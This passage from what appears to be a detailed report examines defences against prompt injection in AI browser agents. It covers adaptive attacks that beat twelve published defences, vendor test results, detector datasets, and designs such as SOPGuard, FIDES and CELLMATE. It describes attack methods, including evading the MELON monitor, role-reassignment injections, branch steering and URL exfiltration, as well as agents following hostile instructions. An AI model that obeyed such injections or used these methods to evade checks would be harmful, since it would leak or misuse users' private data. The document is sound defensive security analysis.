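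Classifiers work outside the agent's model. One kind scores each page before the agent acts on it, and the browser blocks the page or warns the user if the score is too high. To get past it, an attacker needs text that gets a low score but that the agent still follows. Another kind, such as the guardrail that Lee and colleagues built, reviews the agent's actions, so the attacker has to make the action itself look like something the user wants.

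### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve published defences. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers argued that earlier tests had mostly reused old attacks, or used automated ones that took no account of the defence.

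Their main automated attack on agents was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful injections, much as in SOPBench. In a second method, the attacking model also learned from each result through reinforcement learning, which makes successful outputs more likely. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

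Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. These are the results for the other ten:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Succeeded in every case |
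| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Scan text with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Succeeded in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

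Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it removes the user's request and asks the agent only to summarise what its tools returned in the first run. If the agent takes the same action again, that action must have been prompted by the tool output, since the user's request is gone. Attackers who knew this wrote text that told the agent to take the harmful action unless it was summarising, in which case it should produce a harmless summary. The agent then acted differently in the two runs, so MELON did not detect the attack.

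On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded in every scenario.

The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, so they deliberately gave the attackers advantages. They set no tight limit on computing power and let the search use each classifier's confidence score, which the maker of a closed product would normally hide. The results are good evidence that a determined attacker can get past any of these defences, but the researchers did not measure how much work that takes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because these block unsophisticated attacks.

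### Anthropic's figures for browser agents

Anthropic publishes detailed prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. VentureBeat pointed out that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave separate figures for browsers, coding and other settings, while other developers' cards did not.

The newest results, from October 2026, are for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attacks in coding and computer use about as well as Anthropic's largest models. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, mostly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

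Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Anthropic gave much more detail in July, in the card for Opus 5. Its browser test has 129 scenarios that the models never saw in training, with attacks by professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a system in order to test it. Each scenario allows ten attempts, and a program checks whether the attack worked. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, a product that can use the browser. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts:

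| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |

Auto mode combines a filter on what the agent reads with a classifier that can block what it does. With Opus 4.8, it cut successful injection attempts from about 400 to one, so most of the protection came from the safeguards. The model also matters, but not in a simple way. Mythos 5 did about as badly as Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 did better with thinking off, at 17.8%.

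Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If an attacker could break a share *p* of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no break in 129 would be

(1 − p)¹²⁹

which is still 5% when *p* is 2.3%. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about one scenario in 43.

The table also omits a setting that many users have, the filter without auto mode. Cowork always runs the filter on incoming text, but the browser test covers only the two extremes. In the card's other tests, the filter alone had a smaller effect, reducing the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.0% to 2.1% in coding and from 7.1% to 5.1% in computer use.

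Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.25%. But if the same wording tends to get past both, the combined miss rate could be close to 5%. Nasr and colleagues reported that their attacks still got through several guardrails combined. Auto mode's layers check different things, which gives it an advantage over a stack of similar filters, and the results so far support this. However, although Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, the card doesn't state whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them, which would be a harder test.

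In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated browser attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards and 8.0% without any. The attacker and the number of attempts differed from the 2026 test, so the fall from 1.4% to zero doesn't establish a trend. The 2026 figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because both models faced the same 129 scenarios.

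### OpenAI's and Google's models

Anthropic's July card also compares Anthropic's models with competitors' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The organisers chose the attacks because they worked on many models.

An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% for Sol's sister model, Luna. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be compared fairly because competitors had used it to develop the attacks.

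The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, so the figures don't show how the models would do against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison should have favoured the competitors, if anything. But the benchmark tests models, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's ChatGPT app or Gemini in Chrome would resist attacks with its own filters in place.

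### BrowseSafe and BrowseSafe++

In 2025, Perplexity published BrowseSafe, a dataset for testing detectors. It contains 14,719 web pages in several languages, some with injections and some without. The injections are synthetic, and the harmless pages are not copies of the attacked ones, so a detector could score well by learning which topics or writing styles go with attacks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tried to correct both problems. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity. Their collection has 38,675 pairs, each made up of an attacked page and a clean copy of it. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

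To find these injections, the researchers started with the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged and added a sample of pages that matched any of 25 text patterns. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection. Only 5.3% of the candidates got the required four of six votes, so a flag from the classifier was weak evidence of an attack.

This data is the closest thing so far to a record of what users' agents encounter, and it includes shared documents and email, which the public web scans could not reach. But Chen and colleagues don't report who wrote the injections or whether the agent obeyed any of them at the time, so the data contains no confirmed thefts.

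Each injection's date is the day the classifier detected it or, for a page found by text pattern, the time the agent read the page. The attacks changed over time. The researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by late September 2026. Attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026.

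A developer can use these dates to train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones. But someone may have written an injection before the date it was detected. The collection also misses any injection that neither the classifier nor the text patterns picked up. About 96% of the collected injections are explicit in style, perhaps partly because blunt wording is easier to detect.

### What the detectors miss

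Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. The text detector can read a page as HTML, as Markdown (a simplified text format) or as an accessibility tree, the outline a browser prepares for screen readers. The share of attacks missed follows from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates:

| What the detector reads | Attacks missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
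|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2% | 1.4% |
| Markdown | 6% | 7.4% |
| Accessibility tree | 8% | 5.8% |
| Screenshot | 7% | 6.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models on this test, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. The small detector had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the leading models, so checking every page is practical.

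Detectors caught fewer injections when they read Markdown instead of HTML, and the drop was larger for subtler attacks. Detection fell by 4 percentage points for injections that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and by 14 to 16 points for those that assigned the agent a new role, changed its preferences or advertised a fake tool.

False alarms are a serious problem because real attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1.35% of clean pages would produce nearly 1,700 false alarms for each page with an injection. The clean pages in BrowseSafe++ may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the real number may be lower. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but it then misses more attacks.

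A model can also follow an injection that it is able to recognise. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to check pages for injections and, separately, to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also identified that injection in the separate check. Claude Sonnet 5 both identified and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

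Sonnet 5's attack success rate was 20% in Chen and colleagues' test but under 1% in Anthropic's browser test, and much of the gap may come from how each test defines success. Chen and colleagues counted any move towards the injected instruction as a success, even adopting a tone it asked for. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if its program confirmed that the injection had worked.

### Adaptive attacks on newer models

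*BrowseSafe++* also applies the main idea of *The Attacker Moves Second* to newer models, though not to the same twelve defences. Its attack, BrowseSafe-Adapt, places an injection from the collection in a test page. If the agent doesn't obey, one model works out why and another rewrites the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The researchers ran the attack on 1,024 tasks for each of seven agents.

The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The revised injections succeeded on 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models. For the two strongest models, the rates were much lower when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, for example by sending a message, rather than just give a false answer: 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

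The researchers then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 79% | 60% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 94% | 84% |
| Agent completed the user's task on a clean page | 98% | 91% |

The detector blocked 95% of the original injections, but the attacker usually found wording that got past it. The detector slowed attacks but had some drawbacks for users. In 14 cases, the attack worked because of the block or in spite of it. In some of these, the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

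### A hundred attempts at 1%

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table compares this formula with results from several tests. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface come from VentureBeat. The rest come from BrowseSafe-Adapt.

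| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 79% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 64 | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 64 | 32% | 95% |

Repeating an attack helps less than the formula predicts when some situations are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but someone who picks a scenario at random and tries the attack there 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Opus 5's results are close to this pattern. In Anthropic's computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

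An attacker who revises the injection after each failure gains more from repeated attempts than the formula predicts, because the 64th version draws on how the agent responded to earlier ones. This is why attacks on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 succeeded so much more often than the first-attempt success rates suggest.

Ranking models by their first-attempt rate can give the wrong order. Sonnet 5 followed the original injections about four times as often as GPT-5.5, but the adaptive attacker succeeded less than half as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5.

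Outside a test, the number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the target. Anthropic points out that attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to hijack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Zenity got around the first problem by practising on its own copy of Comet.

### Whether a low rate is enough

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title, and there is a reasonable case for it. Without safeguards, the attack success rate on the same 129 scenarios fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5, and auto mode stopped all the remaining attacks. Ordinary browsers have always had exploitable bugs too, but people use them for banking because attacks are rare and expensive enough. If injection success rates keep falling, agents could reach a similar position.

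Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* that even a 1% attack success rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank, email and work systems. He prefers specialised agents with limits enforced by code, which is close to what he built at the browser-agent company he founded. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

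Rough arithmetic shows why both views can seem right. Suppose an agent reads 50 web pages a day, one page in 124,000 contains an injection, and 1% of those injections succeed. The agent then has about a 0.15% chance of being hijacked in a year, and most injections on the public web wouldn't steal anything. Many people would accept that risk. But with ten million users, the same rates produce nearly 15,000 hijackings a year, and criminals would have a reason to plant more and better injections.

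The average also understates the risk to the people most likely to be targeted. An attacker who wants one company's files can send its staff a calendar invitation containing an injection, so the rarity of injections on the web doesn't protect them. If the attacker has already tested and revised the text, the relevant success rate is the one after revision, which was at least 31% in the BrowseSafe-Adapt tests.

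Steady improvement in training and filters makes it safer to let an agent compare products or summarise public pages, where a mistake does little harm. It does much less to justify letting an agent move money or read private files without asking. A single successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm in those cases, and no developer has published a test in which attackers with full knowledge of the safeguards and plenty of attempts never succeeded.

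## Limits on what an agent can carry between sites

Other defences are built on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, so they limit what the agent can do afterwards. Software around the model restricts which sites the agent may use, or what data it may move from one site to another.

One reason Wang and colleagues tried limiting what an agent can carry between sites is that none of the five injection detectors they tested had both few misses and few false alarms. They ran the detectors on pages from SOPBench, their test of whether agents copy private data to other sites. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacked pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the attacks.

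### SOPGuard and a stolen card number

Wang and colleagues' alternative, SOPGuard, applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. It records which site each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent writes anything into a page. They built it into BrowserOS.

Suppose a user asks the agent about their cards at bank.com, then asks it to reply to a comment on reddit.com. The comment contains an attacker's instruction to include the card number in the reply.

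1. The agent reads the bank's page. SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the label (https, bank.com, 443).
2. The agent tells the user which card expires first and gives its number. That sentence appears on no web page, so SOPGuard has the agent's model work out which stored items it came from. The model picks the bank's page, and the sentence gets the bank's label too.
3. The agent reads the Reddit thread, which gets the label (https, reddit.com, 443), and falls for the injected instruction.
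4. The agent tries to type a reply that contains the card number. SOPGuard looks up the labels for that text, consulting the model again if the database has no match, and finds the bank's label.
5. The bank's origin differs from Reddit's, so SOPGuard stops the write and shows a pop-up that names both origins. The reply goes into the page only if the user clicks "Approve".

In general, if the agent derived a text *x* from a set of stored items *J*, then *x* gets all of their labels:

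O(x) = ⋃ O(j), for every j in J

The agent can write *x* into page *k* without a warning only if O(x) contains no origin other than o(k).

Finding *J* is hard because an agent may summarise the data it reads, average it or combine it with other data, whereas a script that reads another page gets the data unchanged. SOPGuard could avoid the problem by giving everything the agent writes the labels of every site it has visited, but then one visit to the bank would make every later comment on Reddit trigger a warning.

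### What SOPGuard's zero means

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS's violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00, both under attack and in the iframe test without an attacker. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the extra model calls cost money. On four benchmarks of ordinary web tasks, the average score rose or fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant, though five runs per combination could easily be too few to detect a small loss.

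Wang and colleagues don't count a write as a violation if the user approves it. The figure of zero violations therefore means that SOPGuard interrupted every unauthorised write in the benchmark, but it doesn't measure whether a hurried user would approve one.

The result also depends on correct labels. Wang and colleagues had people work out the true labels for a series of texts, then compared these with each model's labels. Their score divides the number of labels that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

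If the model leaves out the bank's label, the card number can go to Reddit without a warning. Adding a label that doesn't belong gives the user a needless pop-up. Some omissions are harmless, such as when a text combines bank and airline data and the model omits only the airline's label, because the bank's label still stops the write.

An attacker can also target the labels. Wang and colleagues tried injections that told the model to treat the Reddit page as the only source of the reply. On 100 test cases, hand-written injections hardly raised the violation rate, and optimised ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. The attack is difficult because the same text has to fool the model twice, first into leaking the data and then into mislabelling it. Still, SOPGuard gets its labels from the same model the attacker has just fooled, and Wang and colleagues concede that stronger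 attacks may be possible.

SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses a tool that writes into a page, for example by filling in a text box. Opening a web address isn't writing into a page, so a hijacked agent might still open an address on the attacker's server that contains the card number, as several of the demonstrated attacks did. SOPGuard also doesn't stop an agent from copying a private message into a public comment on the same site, or from clicking a button that deletes something.

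### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's design for Chrome restricts where the agent can go. Parker explains that for each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on those on the second.

If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go on the first list and a grocery shop on the second. An injected instruction on the recipe site could not make the agent open the user's banking site, because that site is on neither list. Chrome can also stop content from unlisted origins, such as an advert in a frame, reaching the model.

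The design also includes a fixed check that limits any web address the model writes to known, public ones. This should block the usual trick of leaking a secret by adding it to the end of an address.

If all of this works as planned, data from the listed sites can reach only sites on the second list. The lists don't stop leaks between listed sites. For example, if a user asks for help answering a Reddit comment with details from their email, both sites are on the lists, which would then allow any other email to reach Reddit.

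Chrome checks the agent's actions with a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which is built with Gemini and approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no raw page content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. After a rejection, the agent gets feedback and tries a different plan. If the agent keeps failing, it can hand the task back to the user.

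Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata includes the text that the agent is about to type. The critic can't detect a card number in a Reddit reply without that text, but including it may still expose the critic to some of the attacker's wording.

Parker's post describes the design as of December 2025 and gives no attack success rates or task completion rates. Google started with a simpler version, and Gemini still read unrelated frames in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit. The full design is a plausible plan, but outsiders can't yet judge how well it works.

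### Who decides which sites are relevant

How well the lists work depends on which origins are added to them. In Chrome, the agent proposes an origin, and what Parker calls a "trustworthy gating function" accepts or refuses it. For visits to new sites, that function is a variant of the critic, so a language model makes at least some of these decisions.

A gate that accepts or rejects each site the agent proposes to visit is in a better position to judge the site than the agent's own model, because the gate doesn't see the page. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the attacker's page presented a visit to WhatsApp as part of signing up for a newsletter. A gate that had only the user's request and the proposed site would have had little reason to accept WhatsApp.

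A vague request makes it much harder to decide which sites an agent should be allowed to use. If someone asks an agent to sort out their travel for Friday, it might need their email, calendar, airline and bank. A narrow list of sites would make the task fail, while a broad one would give a hijacked agent access to a lot of data. And if the user asks the agent to deal with their latest email, the sender can influence which sites are relevant.

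Users could instead name the sites themselves, which is safe but tedious, or a company could set the list for its staff. A browser maker has some reason to allow more sites, since users notice when an agent refuses a task but rarely notice when an attack is prevented. Parker writes that Google will adjust the gate to reduce unnecessary friction while improving security, but these aims will sometimes conflict.

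### Planning before reading

An attacker has less influence if the agent decides what to do before it reads anything untrusted. Willison proposed one version of this, the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans the task and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues that also influenced Chrome's critic, builds on this pattern. Meng, Feng and colleagues write in *CELLMATE* (2025) that it separates trusted from untrusted material and uses only the trusted part to determine which actions the agent takes and where data may go.

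Suppose that, at a user's request, an agent plans to fetch an article, summarise it and email the summary to the user's colleague. Hostile text in the article can spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent email anyone else or search the user's inbox, because nothing in the article can change the plan.

This defense depends on the user's request being trustworthy and each tool doing one well-defined thing. It protects the plan and the routes data may take, but it doesn't ensure that the summary is true.

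The drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. An agent can't list the steps for "do what Sam's last email asks" until something has read the email. Web browsing is also hard to plan, because an agent often doesn't know which buttons a page has until it opens the page.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In their version, the plan includes steps that check what is on the screen before acting. According to Meng and colleagues, this allows "branch steering", in which an attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. For example, a fake "sold out" notice might send the agent to a more expensive seller.

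### Information-flow control

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues from Microsoft apply an older security technique to the same problem. Their system, FIDES, gives all data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source, and it is untrusted if any source is untrusted. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text that draws on both.

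FIDES can then check two rules before each use of a tool:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to that decision.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule blocks a plain agent almost immediately. If a user asks it to send their three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the agent has to read the emails first. Because the emails are untrusted, every decision the agent makes after reading them is untrusted too, so it can't send the message.

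FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails in a variable, a named container that the planning model can refer to without seeing its contents. The model outputs an instruction to send the variable's contents to the colleague, and the rule allows it because that instruction depends only on the user's request. If the user wants a summary, a quarantined model writes one into a second variable.

When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A hostile email can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to the planning model.

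Costa and colleagues prove that labels of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that rules out copying secret data directly to somewhere an attacker can see. Indirect leaks are still possible. If an agent opened one public page when a bank balance was above $10,000 and another when it was below, someone who saw which page it opened would learn something about the balance. Preventing these leaks too would mean blocking nearly every outward action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

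The proof assumes that data is labelled correctly when it enters the system and that the user's messages, the system's settings and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It doesn't cover side channels such as timing. A company can probably label its own databases fairly well, but a Gmail page that mixes the user's drafts with strangers' messages is harder to label because it can need several labels.

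Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use tools. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but none of the designs they tested, including FIDES, was safe with the policies switched off. The protection therefore comes from enforcing the policies and not from the hidden variables alone.

With the policies enforced on both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery lowered task performance by 6.3%. Neither comparison measures how much task performance is lost in total by adding security, which is the gap between FIDES with its policies on and an ordinary agent with none.

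The tools in these tests had clear meanings, such as sending a message or creating a calendar event. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on where the button is. The system enforcing the policy therefore has to determine what a click will do before it can allow or block it.

### CELLMATE and rules for web requests

Meng and colleagues deal with this by looking at the browser's requests instead of the agent's clicks. Any action that changes something on a website eventually makes the browser send the site's server a request with a definite meaning. On GitLab, for instance, adding a key that gives someone access to an account always sends a request to the same address, whatever the agent clicked to get there.

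Restricting the agent's own tools doesn't work well. In one case, an agent that was blocked from navigating straight to Hacker News searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. A rule that restricts requests applies to both routes.

CELLMATE, their browser extension, needs two things from a website's developers or another trusted source. The first is an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The second is a set of policies for those actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or attach a condition, for example a limit of $50 on orders. (A limit on the number of orders is also sensible, as otherwise the agent could place two for $49.)

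When the user types a request, CELLMATE has a language model pick the smallest set of policies that would let the agent carry it out. The model receives only the request and the policies, so a hostile page can't influence it. The user confirms the choice, and CELLMATE then denies any action the chosen policies don't allow.

To test CELLMATE, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and give an attacker access to the account, among other things. The user's task only required reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

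This test is tougher than most in that its result doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is, because the scripts did exactly what the attacker wanted. But it covers only one site, and all 12 attacks needed an action that the policy ruled out. Meng and colleagues left out the Reddit attacks in the benchmark they used because those attacks misuse an action the user has allowed, posting a comment.

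CELLMATE doesn't check a comment's contents or where they came from. If the user has allowed the agent to comment on Reddit, a comment containing a card number goes through. SOPGuard has the opposite gap, since it would flag the card number but not the deletion of a project. The two could work together, though nobody has reported testing the combination.

CELLMATE's biggest assumption is that websites will publish accurate sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote the one for GitLab by hand, and it covers 51 of the site's functions. They argue that developers already maintain similar files for other purposes. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user is no better protected than without CELLMATE. Meng and colleagues also assume that no other extension interferes with the browser's requests and that the agent can't open local files or change browser settings. CELLMATE can't yet check WebSockets,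 the open connections that many sites use for live updates.

CELLMATE increased page-loading time by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent completes while using CELLMATE, but their test of policy selection gives some idea. Three leading models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. For the 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a price limit, the models got everything right on 81% to 97% of tasks.

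Some of the mistakes gave the agent too few permissions. One model let the agent create a list but not rename it, although the user had asked for both. The task would then fail unless the user noticed the omission in the confirmation window. CELLMATE also refuses requests that don't name a website, such as "purchase a coffee maker" without "on Amazon".

### A planner that can't see the page

Lee and colleagues built a guardrail that requires no cooperation from websites. BrowserOS and Nanobrowser both split their work between a planner, which decides the next stage of the task, and a navigator, which reads the page and chooses each click. The guardrail stops page content from reaching the planner. A second model then compares each of the navigator's actions with the plan, the user's request and the earlier actions, and blocks any that don't fit.

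Lee and colleagues ran it on 100 tasks for each product:

| | Attack success, no guardrail | Attack success, guardrail | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Nanobrowser | 52% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

On BrowserOS, most of the protection came from changing what the planner could read. With that change alone, the navigator still tried to follow the injected instruction in 15 of the 100 attacks, and the second model blocked those 15. Nanobrowser's planner already worked without page content, so all of the protection there came from the second model.

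Lee and colleagues call BrowserOS's 6-percentage-point loss of task success modest, but BrowserOS had completed only 20 tasks to begin with, so the number it completed fell by nearly a third. With samples this small, some of the drop may be chance, but the cause they suggest is plausible. In one failed task, the user wanted to subscribe to a trending post on a Pittsburgh forum. The original planner could see that the page listed posts by popularity and picked a suitable one. The planner without page content chose a post about pizza because it could not tell what was trending.

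The zeros are less reliable than they look, because the second model is also a language model and an attacker may be able to mislead it. It also receives the navigator's reason for each action, which can repeat the attacker's story. In one published example, the navigator tried to visit an unfamiliar login page and gave company security policy as the reason. The second model rejected this reason, but a more plausible one might have worked. Chrome's critic is designed to receive less of this material.

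The attacks were also easy to spot because each one only tried to send the agent to an unrelated address. Lee and colleagues did not adapt them to the guardrail. Zenity's calendar invitation, which made every step look like part of accepting a meeting, would be a much better test.

### Separate agents and logged-out browsing

Two blunter measures avoid most of these judgements. One is to give each origin its own agent, with its own history and no access to the other origins. An injected comment on Reddit would then reach an agent that has never seen the user's bank or email. The Reddit attack on Comet would have failed when the agent tried to open Gmail.

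A stolen card number can still pass between separate agents if they share a memory or report to a coordinating model that reads everything they write, so the designer would again need labels. Separate agents also don't prevent attacks within one site. When Trail of Bits got an agent to leak Instagram messages, the hostile text and the private messages were both on Instagram. An email account can likewise contain both. Unless the browser also restricts web addresses, an attacker could still tell an agent assigned to one site to open a site the attacker controls.

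Users can also run the agent in a browser session where they aren't signed in to anything, a setting OpenAI offered in Atlas. A hijacked agent then has no accounts to misuse. It can't do tasks that need an account, but this setup works for reading reviews, comparing prices or researching a trip. The agent can still leak whatever the user typed into the request, and a hostile page can still make it recommend the wrong product. If the agent can open local files or reach other programs on the computer, being signed out of websites doesn't protect those.

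Both measures have an advantage over SOPGuard's labels and Chrome's gate because they don't require a model to make a correct decision during an attack. The guarantee is easy to state, a browser can enforce it with ordinary code, and the loss of function is predictable.

### Tasks that have to cross sites

Much of a browser agent's appeal is that it can work across sites, such as by adding a shopping list from an email to a cart or sending a friend the delivery address from an order. The browser can't distinguish these tasks from theft, because both move private text from one origin to another and the difference is whether the user wanted the transfer.

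The table applies each design to two requests: "add the shopping list in my email to my Amazon cart" and "do what my landlord's latest email asks". The answers follow from how the designs work, but nobody has tested these cases.

| Design | Shopping list | Landlord's email |
|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Asks the user before typing the list into Amazon | Asks whenever text from the email goes to another site |
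| Agent Origin Sets | Works if the gate accepts both sites | The gate has to guess which sites the email will require |
| FIDES | Can pass the list on as data if the policy lets Amazon receive it | Blocks consequential steps, because untrusted text chose them |
| CELLMATE | Works if both sites have sitemaps and the right policies are active | Refuses the request or blocks sites it didn't name |
| Planner and checker | Works if the plan includes both sites | The planner can't see the email, so it can't plan the steps |
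| Separate agents | The user copies the list across | The user passes on the instructions |
| Logged-out browsing | Can't open the mailbox | Can't open the mailbox |

Most of the designs can handle the shopping list, because the user names both sites and says what should move between them. The email in Gmail could still contain items the user never wrote down, but the harm would be limited to unwanted items in the shopping cart.

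An email from the user's landlord is difficult for all of these defences, because the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions, which the defences exist to prevent. If the email asks for a meter reading, the agent should probably send one. If it asks for the rent to go to a new bank account, it may be a common kind of fraud, and the agent can't use labels or a list of sites to distinguish a landlord who has changed banks from a criminal who has taken over the landlord's email. A person could phone the landlord to check. For requests like this, a cautious design has to stop and ask the user, and its safety then depends on whether the user reads the question carefully.

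## Limits on files, commands and approvals

An agent that stays on the sites its user named can still do harm if it can open files or run commands on the user's computer. Limiting its access to files and commands leaves a hijacked agent with less to steal and fewer ways to send data out. Most products ask the user for approval when the agent needs to exceed a limit, so the quality of those requests matters as much as the limits.

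### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only files the user picks | Searching the disk for something worth stealing | Theft of the picked files, one of which may contain the attacker's instructions |
| Folder limit | Access outside the chosen folder | Passwords and keys stored inside it |
| Read-only access | Deleting files, altering them, or planting files that other programs will run | Theft |
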